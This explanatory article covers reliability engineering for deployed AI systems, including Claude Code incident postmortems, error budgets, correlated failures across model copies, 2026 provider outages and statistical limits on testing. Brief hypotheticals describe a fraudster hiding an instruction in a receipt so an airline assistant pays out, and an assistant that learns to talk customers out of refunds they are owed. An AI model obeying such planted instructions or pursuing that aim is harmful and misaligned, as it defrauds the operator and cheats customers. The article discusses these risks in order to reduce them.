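# Engineering reliability of AI systems deployed quickly and at scale

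## What it means for a deployed AI system to be reliable

Reliability engineering deals with how often and how badly things fail. It developed around hardware such as engines and electronics, where engineers can count the failures, and internet companies later adapted it to online services. Its application to artificial intelligence is newer and less settled. A chat assistant or a program that writes software may serve hundreds of millions of people, and its developer may change it from one week to the next, so a faulty change can reach many users before anyone notices. Reliability engineering for AI aims to make such mistakes rarer, find them sooner and limit the damage.

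Almost everyone who uses an AI model uses it as part of a larger system. The model, which gets most of the public attention, is a very large set of numbers that a developer has fitted to data and that turns input text into output text. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a deployed system as a combination of data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. Any of these can introduce an error into an answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

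### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to find out why a test fails. The request enters through the product, which is the application on the programmer's screen, with its menus, usage limits and default settings. One default sets how long the model reasons before it answers. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered it from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem (a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards). Users complained that the assistant had become less intelligent, though most of them kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision about a month later. The software had followed its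 settings correctly, and the error was in the choice of default.

The next component is the harness, the code around the model that assembles what the model receives: standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and the model's own earlier reasoning. The model has no other record of the session, so it can't use anything the harness leaves out. Later that March, Anthropic changed the harness to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion recur on every later turn. The assistant kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test.

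A third fault that spring was a single line of instructions, added in April to make the model less wordy. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no sign that the change made the system worse. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Willison (2026), commenting from outside the company, attributed all three faults to the harness and none to the models, while Anthropic places the choice of default in the product layer. The boundary between harness and product layer is unclear, and it hardly matters to the user.

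The harness passes the request to the inference stack, the hardware and software that run the trained model. This layer sends the request to a suitable server and spreads the calculation over many chips. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in this layer in August and September 2025, during which the service kept answering. Some requests went to servers configured for a different job, a faulty setting occasionally dropped Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler fault made the software pick the wrong tokens.

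The remaining failures start with an error in the model itself. Pan and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI. In both cases the surrounding system also failed, because nothing in it, including human readers, stopped the model's false text from reaching the customer.

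With an agent such as Claude Code, the model's first output may be a command rather than a final answer. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, perhaps dozens of times. Some failures don't come from any single layer. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, so the repair is wrong even though each part did roughly its job.

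### Reliability, capability, security and alignment

Here, reliability means how dependably a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. Capability is what the system can do at its best or on average. People often confuse the two because a model's test score is usually an average.

An imaginary airline assistant, which answers fare questions and pays out refunds, shows how these properties come apart. Say it gets 95 of 100 test questions right. That measures its capability. The score leaves open whether the same five questions fail every time, in which case the airline can route them to a clerk, or whether every question fails one time in twenty, in which case a customer can't fully trust any single answer. (How to measure that difference in agents is a subject of its own.)

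Security concerns deliberate attacks. The same assistant might serve honest customers without error for a year and then pay a fraudster who hid an instruction in an uploaded receipt. Alignment is the match between the system's aims and conduct and what its developers and users intend. If training rewarded the assistant for closing conversations quickly, it might learn to consistently talk customers out of refunds that the airline owes them. It would be very dependable at closing conversations, but misaligned. A system designed with good aims can also be undependable, for example if a bad server setting makes it return gibberish.

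Whether reliability is distinct from security and alignment depends on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count policy violations, unauthorized actions and privacy breaches alongside wrong results, so some security and alignment problems are also reliability failures under their definition. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) instead separates withstanding hazards, identifying them, and steering the system, and uses the word "alignment" only for steering. The practical difference between reliability and alignment work is probably that engineers can reduce the rate of a failure that somebody has described and can detect, whereas much alignment research deals with behavior that nobody yet knows how to specify or check.

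### What a reliability claim has to contain

The claim "the assistant is 99% reliable" means nothing on its own. Pan and colleagues hold that such a claim needs a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence. The airline might claim that when ticket holders ask in English about published fares, no more than one answer in a thousand contradicts the published rules in any quarter, as judged by clerks who check a random sample.

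Pan and colleagues would count a right answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure, since the same reasoning may produce a wrong answer next time. They would count it as a success when an assistant recognizes that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. The first rule is strict and hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning can be a plausible explanation made up after the fact. The second rule needs a limit, because otherwise an assistant that passed every question to a person would score perfectly.

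The operational envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds. Jacob Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) gives an example of what happens outside it. A program that picked out names in text was 92% accurate on one collection of documents and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. Both figures were correct, but each depended on the documents as well as the program.

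Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident records afterwards. It must include exposure, the amount of use during which the failures occurred. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars from four companies in California dropped out of autonomous mode. The companies rank differently by raw count than by events per mile.

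Even a proper rate can be misleading if its uncertainty is underestimated. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with an estimated slope of −0.021 on a logarithmic scale and a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate) of 0.011. That calculation assumes that events arrive independently, but the variance of the monthly counts was about twice what independence would predict. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by the square root of that factor, raising it to 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is too little to show that the cars had improved. Few AI assistants have public records as good as these, since incident reports seldom include the number of requests that went well.

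Evidence also goes out of date, because it applies only to the configuration that was tested. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again whenever the model, instructions, tools or workflow change. The April 2026 instruction about length illustrates why, since a coding score fell after one line of the instructions changed, even though the models stayed the same. But the affected parts are hard to identify. In ordinary software an engineer can often trace which parts depend on a changed line, whereas any sentence in a language model's instructions may influence any answer. The safest course is therefore to retest nearly everything, and Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. Evidence can also go out of date when the developer changes nothing. If the airline revises its fares and the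 assistant's documents aren't updated, last month's test results no longer show how well the assistant performs.

### Service level objectives and error budgets

Operators of online services already have a method for stating how much failure is acceptable. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service level objective (SLO) as a target value, or range of values, for a measured level of service. The measurement is usually the ratio of good events to all events. The error budget is 100% minus the target, which is the amount of failure the objective permits in a period. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% target receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it may fail 3,000 of them. One outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

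The same 99.9% target can apply to time. Google's *Availability Table* lists 43.2 minutes of allowed downtime in a 30-day month at 99.9%. A 99.99% target allows a little over four minutes. Google mostly counts requests instead of minutes for its own services, because a service that runs worldwide is nearly always up somewhere.

Google's *Embracing Risk* argues for allowing some failure because of cost and speed. Each further step in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the one before it, and a person whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. Change is also the leading cause of outages, so a team that tolerated no failure could never update anything. Under an error budget, which sets how much failure is allowed, developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, releases stop and the effort goes into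 testing and repair. The people who want to release and the people responsible for outages can then argue about a number instead of each other's motives.

A budget of this kind counts all failures equally, though Google concedes that some are worse than others. In a contacts application, a profile picture that fails to load is a nuisance, but if the application showed one user's private contacts to another, Google would consider shutting the service down until engineers had fixed the problem.

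A more basic gap for AI systems is that a count of server errors can miss wrong answers. In Google's worked example, a request fails only if the server returns an internal error code, and every other response counts as a success. Under that rule, a confident, false statement about bereavement fares counts as a success, and so does every garbled answer from the summer of 2025. In the worst hour that August, 16% of requests to one of Anthropic's models went to the wrong kind of server, yet the count of server errors might not have changed. If each of those requests counted as a failure, and traffic were even over the month, that hour alone would have used 22% of the monthly error budget for a 99.9% target, and five such hours would have exceeded it.

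The method allows an objective for correctness, and Google describes two ways to measure it. One is to feed the system inputs whose right outputs are already known, and the other is to compute the right answer independently and compare. Either works well for Google's example, the league table of a mobile game. Correctness is much harder to measure for open-ended questions, because judging the answer may take an expert or another model, and a fixed set of test questions may not resemble what people ask.

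Companies have begun to treat output quality as part of the service. Anthropic logged the 2025 faults as *Model output quality* (2025) on its public status page, where companies normally announce outages. Guidance from Google Cloud recommends error-budget alerts for AI systems and separate monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data or in the model's performance. Monitoring the data for drift is useful, but it detects changes rather than errors, so a system that has been wrong since its first day may show no drift.

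### Steinhardt's two questions

In the same 2015 essay, Steinhardt distinguished whether AI deserves as much engineering care as other technologies, such as bridges, from whether it needs precautions beyond those engineers would consider typical. Arguments about AI safety tend to merge these questions.

He answered yes to the question about bridges, even in the short term, and he thought machine learning fell short of that ordinary standard. He considered the engineers' software good and blamed the trained models, which he called opaque, monolithic, fragile and poorly understood. By monolithic he meant that nobody can change one part of a model's behaviour and trust the rest to stay the same. He was writing about models with hundreds of thousands of parameters, the fitted numbers inside them. Today's models are vastly larger, but the same complaint could appear in a postmortem from 2026.

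He was more tentative about whether precautions beyond the typical were needed. He answered "likely yes" in the long term, for systems able to outperform people in nearly every domain, and he counted only dangers that could materially affect a large fraction of the world's population. His reasons included the difficulty of giving a machine the right values and the chance that its abilities would change too fast for trial and error.

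People who agree that AI should be built as carefully as a bridge still disagree about how far the methods of bridge engineering apply to it. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) discusses the complaint that researchers worried about catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) have neglected to write proper engineering specifications for it. Its author, who spent six years as a physicist at an engineering research firm, thinks the researchers now trying to write them are wasting their time. The author finds some truth in the complaint, and directs it at OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI.

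## Estimating how much harm one error can do

An error budget leaves out how much harm each failure does. A rough estimate of the harm from a single fault multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = uses per day × share of uses affected × harm per affected use × days until the fault is fixed

If an assistant handles 10 million requests a day and a faulty change spoils 0.8% of its answers, users get 80,000 bad answers a day. If each one wastes five minutes of somebody's time, and engineers need three days to find and fix the fault, users lose 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. At 16%, the share in the worst hour of Claude's 2025 routing fault, the change would spoil 1.6 million answers a day, and users would lose 400,000 hours over the three days.

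Because the quantities multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm, and a fault that affects few requests for a long time can do more harm than one that affects many requests briefly. A fault that affects 16% of requests for one hour spoils about 67,000 answers, while one that affects 0.8% for 30 days spoils 2.4 million, 36 times as many.

Planning with averages can therefore give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a company thinks those two faults are equally likely. The average share is 8.4% and the average duration is about 15 days, and multiplying them gives 12.6 million bad answers. The true average of the two outcomes is 1.2 million. The estimate is about ten times too high because large faults tend to be short, so it is safer to estimate the harm from each kind of fault separately and then average the results.

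An estimate of the harm per affected use can also be too low if it misses rare, severe errors. Suppose that 99,999 of every 100,000 bad answers cost ten cents each and the remaining one costs a million dollars. The average is about $10, and nearly all of it comes from the rare case. An engineer who examined 1,000 bad answers would probably see only ten-cent ones and underestimate the average harm by a factor of about 100.

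### Users, actions and quiet faults

Wide deployment raises the number of uses. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026, so a fault that reached 0.8% of them would affect 9.6 million people. In October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. If use per person has stayed the same, a Gemini fault now does about 54% more harm than an identical one did a year before.

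Greater capability has two opposite effects. A better model usually makes fewer mistakes, which lowers the share of uses affected, but companies also let a better model act where an earlier one only advised. Suppose the airline assistant recommends $200 refunds to a clerk, who catches nine wrong recommendations out of ten. Each wrong recommendation then costs the airline $20 on average. If the assistant pays the refunds itself, each mistake costs $200, even though the model is no worse than before. It would have to make a tenth as many mistakes for the airline to break even. (Limits on what an agent may do without approval can restore part of the clerk's check.)

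The time until a fault is fixed includes the time before anyone notices it. Outages are usually obvious. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a routing error on 3 September 2026 about 34 minutes after it began. But the Claude serving faults of 2025 lasted for weeks, because the bad answers were scattered among good ones.

### Why copies of one model fail together

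A company that replaced a million workers with a million copies of one model might keep the same average error rate but take on much more risk. Suppose each worker or copy makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. If the workers err independently, about 10,000 of them err on any given day, and the number rarely strays from that by more than a few hundred. If the copies share every cause of error, the average is still 10,000 a day, but all million err together on one day in 100 and none err on the other 99.

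Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, since they receive different inputs and choose their words partly at random. A correlation coefficient, written ρ, expresses how far they err together: 0 means independently and 1 means always together. For n workers who each err with probability p, the variance of the number of errors is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of errors typically falls from the average. It rises from about 100 errors when ρ is 0 to about 10,000, as large as the average, when ρ is only 0.01. At that correlation, a million copies average out their mistakes no better than 100 independent workers would.

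When many systems or copies fail together because they share a cause (correlated failure), harm often grows faster than the number of failures. An airline's clerks can look after a few hundred stranded customers on an ordinary day. If every customer needs a clerk at once, most have to wait, and each failure does more damage than it would alone. An estimate of harm per affected use based on ordinary days will therefore be too low for the worst days.

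Correlation also weakens checking. If two independent checkers each miss 1% of errors, they will both miss a given error one time in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss it about one time in 200. A second copy of the same model may therefore be poor at catching the first copy's errors.

### Shared errors across different models

A reviewer model from another company should be more independent, but it may still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers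 would produce agreement a third of the time on the first, where every question has three wrong answers, and 13% of the time on the second.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but using a different company's model removed only a small part of the overlap. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. So the best models, which a careful customer would want for both jobs, tended to make the most similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

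The comparison with random choice probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who missed the same questions would also agree more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could add to the effect, because the most accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. But the more accurate models also made more similar errors in a separate test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones.

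A larger limitation is that the measure covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often a second model would have caught the first one's mistake, which a customer needs to know. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this when they use one model to grade another. The grader accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, and graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Since agreement rose with accuracy, newer models may share more of their errors.

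The same worry applies when many organizations use similar models to make decisions, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. In a theoretical 2021 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can each gain by adopting the most accurate tool for ranking applicants and still make worse hires as a group, because a second employer that uses the same ranking adds no new judgment.

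Kim and colleagues simulated how often an applicant would fail to get an interview anywhere. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Much of that gap may be legitimate, since a weak candidate should rank low with every employer, but any mistake the models share is very hard for an applicant to escape. However, Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument from Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

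### Why a second provider may not be a real backup

Customers also use a second provider to protect against outages. If a provider is down 0.5% of the time, a customer who depends on it alone loses about 44 hours a year. With two providers that fail independently, both are down at once for only 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a shared cause, the figure rises to about four and a half hours. The second provider is still well worth having, but nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the shared cause, which a customer often can't see.

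A shared cause may lie with a supplier. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July 2026 to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic entering and leaving one region. Services first recovered after about three and a half hours. The supplier's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic then set off a second wave of disruption, and full recovery took nearly seven hours. The same failure could have disrupted any other company that relied on that supplier in that region.

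Six weeks later, on 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (SpaceXAI's assistant) all failed for some users during the same few hours. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Anthropic reported errors from about 13:23 UTC and SpaceXAI from 13:30. OpenAI's routing error began at about 14:43 and the company had a fix in place by 15:17, though another period of errors followed. Anthropic said its outage ended at 16:16, and Xinhua reported that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Users also complained about Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

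SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" for an outage at its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee. It did not explain the fault, and Bell (2026) wrote in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that it was unclear which partners the company meant. Anthropic is plausibly one of them, because it had agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (Anthropic, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*) and is in Memphis (Ars Technica, *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX*, 2026).

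But Anthropic described its problem only as an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside supplier. It also runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's hardware. According to the companies' status pages, Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's, but such times are often approximate, so the timing doesn't help much either.

Less evidence connects ChatGPT's problems with those of Claude and Grok. ChatGPT's started more than an hour later, and OpenAI blamed its own routing. Some users on X suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on*. This is speculation, but it is possible in principle. If three providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, customers switching to their backup providers would push the other two to 105%, which could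 cause another outage.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and CircleID found no sign of a major failure that day at Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services or Cloudflare, whose networks and computers many online services share. The overlap may have been at least partly a coincidence. Whether the faults shared a cause made little difference to customers at the time. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a status notice from Duke University's IT office, treated the OpenAI and Claude faults as one incident. For about half an hour, some people who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT, or the reverse, may have been unable to use either.

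### The speed of change

The total harm over a year also depends on how many faults reach users. A team that releases a change every week, with a 2% chance of a serious fault in each, should expect about one such fault a year. Releasing ten times as often, with the same risk per release, would raise that to about ten.

AI has made it much easier to produce changes. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If faults per line had stayed the same, tests and reviews would have to let through only about a forty-fifth of the share of faults they let through before to keep the number reaching users constant. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since some of the new code may be tests and internal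 tools, and AI can review code faster than people can. The filing's figures measure output, so they don't show whether AI-written code has more or fewer faults per line.

AI is also forcing organizations that don't develop it to change faster. When AI tools find a security flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs that software has to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Former security officials have warned that this pressure can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

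The warning followed a week of unrelated-looking failures in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that organizations gave:

| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot worldwide | A failure during a server upgrade, which Microsoft later linked to a hidden defect in a network fix |
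| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights grounded nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed transactions | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Delayed departures | A system outage, with no further detail |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
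| 17 November | Marriott | Website and app sign-ins | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

Only the NSA's outage has a documented link to AI, and the link is indirect. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and an alert in October led to urgent patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, had failed to come back up after the patching. His account fits the agency's own mention of maintenance.

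The evidence that AI played a wider role is much weaker. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or agents. It had begun installing the defective network fix over the summer, so the fix can't have been a response to the October alert, although Microsoft has not said what it was for. The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. An attack did breach an unclassified CIA system in the same period, but that was a separate event. Raj Rajarajan, a cybersecurity researcher in London, expects more incidents of this kind as AI use grows, partly because much of today's infrastructure was not designed for AI's computing demands. He may be right, but none of the stated causes in November involved such demands. Without a count of how often outages of this size normally happen, seven in a week is poor evidence of a common cause.

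More hurried patching seems likely. On the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities urged organizations to install a patch for Java, another very common programming language, after a startup used AI to help find a bug in it. Hale (2026), in *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'*, reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned people to prepare for mass outages to become normal.

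Testing a patch before installing it gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw it repairs. Criminals now use language models to find such flaws by working backwards from published patches, according to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe. Suppose an unpatched company faces a 1% chance per day of an attack that would cost $10 million. Each day of delay then costs $100,000 on average. If a day of testing lowers the chance of a $2 million outage from 5% to 2%, it saves $60,000 on average, which is less than the delay costs, so the company should install the patch without testing it. If the daily chance of attack were 0.3%, the delay would cost only $30,000 and testing would be the better choice. Companies will have good reason to skip the test more often as AI shortens the time attackers need.

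### Central repair and slow adoption

Identical copies fail together, but a provider can also repair them together. OpenAI corrected its routing error without customers having to install anything, whereas each website's operator has to apply a PHP update. If a tenth of the remaining operators do so each day, the average site stays exposed for about ten days after the repair is ready. A central provider can also compare complaints from all its customers and recognize a pattern that each customer alone might dismiss as bad luck.

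This is a large advantage over older kinds of software, and over a human workforce, which no employer can retrain overnight. It helps less with quiet faults, where most of the delay may come before anyone notices them. A bad repair can also spread as quickly as a good one. For example, a network fix introduced the defect behind Microsoft's November outage.

Slow adoption limits harm in fields where a single mistake is very costly. For example, a hospital system might make 1,000 decisions a day, with each bad one costing $5,000, while a consumer chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, with each bad one costing 50 cents. If their error rates and repair times are the same, their expected harm is equal. If the hospital system then made 100 times as many decisions without becoming more reliable, its expected harm would also be 100 times as large.

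Regulation is one reason such growth takes time. Anthropic says its customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing capacity in their own regions to meet compliance requirements and rules on where data may be stored. But Anthropic is expanding abroad partly to meet these needs, so hospitals and banks can't count on low exposure to protect them for long.

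## Setting a failure target and working out how much testing it needs

A developer can set a failure target by working backwards from the harm it is willing to accept:

tolerable failure rate = tolerable harm per year ÷ (uses per year × harm per failure)

Suppose the airline assistant handles 5 million conversations a year, a wrong refund costs $200, and the airline will accept $100,000 a year in such losses. That allows 500 wrong refunds a year, or one in 10,000 conversations. If a clerk catches nine out of ten wrong refunds before they are paid, the assistant can make one in 1,000 conversations. Leaking a customer's passport details is much worse, so the airline might accept only one leak in ten years, or one in 50 million conversations. The two kinds of failure need separate targets, because a single target would be far too strict for refunds or far too loose for leaks.

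### Targets in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators set their limit for catastrophic failures in much the same way. From past records, they estimated about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, so each may occur no more than once per billion hours. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a failure at that rate would occur on average about once every 20 years.

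IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets a failure target based on the hazard. Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel rises dangerously once a year, and the company will accept an explosion once in 2,000 years. The automatic shutdown can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in the standard's third safety level. The standard has separate limits for systems that act only occasionally, like this one, and for systems that work continuously.

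| Category | Failures per demand, at most | Failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Aviation, major failure | – | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aviation, hazardous failure | – | 1 in 10 million |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | – | 1 in 1 billion |

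How strict these figures would be for AI depends on the units. One failure per billion hours is very strict for an aircraft, but a chat service that answered a billion requests a day and failed once per billion requests would fail about once a day.

Both fields also treat software differently from hardware. They set numerical targets for the whole system, but for its software they mostly prescribe how carefully engineers must write and check it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warns that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He also accepts that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case.

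### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its uses, and a developer runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since a system with any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

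p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 tests without a failure is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number might be zero, but 10,000 tests can't show that.

The rule also gives the number of tests a target needs, which is 3 divided by the target failure rate. The airline's refund target of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 tests without a failure, and its leak target of one in 50 million needs 150 million. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, it rises to about 6.3/n.

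A system that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 285,000. Developers may be tempted to retest a system that fails, but the bound no longer holds if they do. A system with a 5% chance of passing has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if nobody has improved it.

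### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but AI tests often are not. Suppose a developer builds 10,000 tests by writing 100 questions and rewording each one 100 times. The variance formula for copies of one model applies here too. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 tests carry about as much information as 198 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.5%, or 15 million failures in a billion uses. Running the same question many times measures how consistently the system answers it, but also reveals little about other questions.

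The tests must also come from the same mix of requests as real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test set, perhaps in a language that nobody on the team speaks, and the system fails on a tenth of those. That produces a million failures in a billion uses, more than three times the bound from 10,000 clean tests, and adding more tests with the same gap would never reveal it. Sampling from past conversations helps, but people find new uses for an assistant as it improves. Attacks are even harder to represent in a test set, because attackers look for requests that make the system fail and then repeat them.

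The bound also depends on the grader recognizing failures. If the grader misses a fifth of them at random, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, which is a small correction. But if a grading model shares the assistant's errors, no number of tests it grades will reveal them.

Test results go out of date when the system changes. A team that changes its system every week therefore has a week to collect its 30,000 or 150 million results, unless it can show that a change did not affect the relevant behavior.

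Pan and colleagues recommend saving effort with accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failures are most likely. Their three methods are running more task cycles, feeding the system corrupted or hostile inputs, and imposing faults on its tools and surroundings. If an engineer knows that every serious failure comes from a difficult 1% of requests, 10,000 tests on those requests without a failure bound the overall rate at three in a million. The same number of tests on a sample of all requests would bound it at three in 10,000. The lower bound is valid only if none of the other 99% of requests cause serious failures, because these tests would miss any that did.

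### Why testing can't establish very low rates

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the usual statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing when a failure could kill people. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand, and any change to the program would mean starting the test again.

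Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the pace at which engineers have found and fixed past ones, but these still need too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and check the versions against one another. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of each version's failures come from a misunderstanding that both teams share, the two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Ruling that out by experiment would take about as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

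Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian statistics, which expresses beliefs about an unknown failure rate as probabilities. If an observer begins with no opinion about the rate and then watches a program run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only about a 0.1% chance of running for a million more. Greater confidence requires strong evidence from another source, such as a mathematical proof or the record of a nearly identical system. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

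AI services have an advantage over aircraft in that they get far more use. An assistant that handles 10 million requests a day reaches 3 billion in 300 days. But by then any failures have already hurt its users, who served as the test subjects. Someone also has to check the answers. At ten cents each, checking all 3 billion would cost $300 million, so in practice a developer checks a sample, and the rule of three applies to the number of answers checked.

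### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

An ordinary test shows only whether the model passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by repeating the request many times, or can calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation.

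Most requests have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few highest. The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score falls in a straight line once the scores are high enough. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate the score of the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000.

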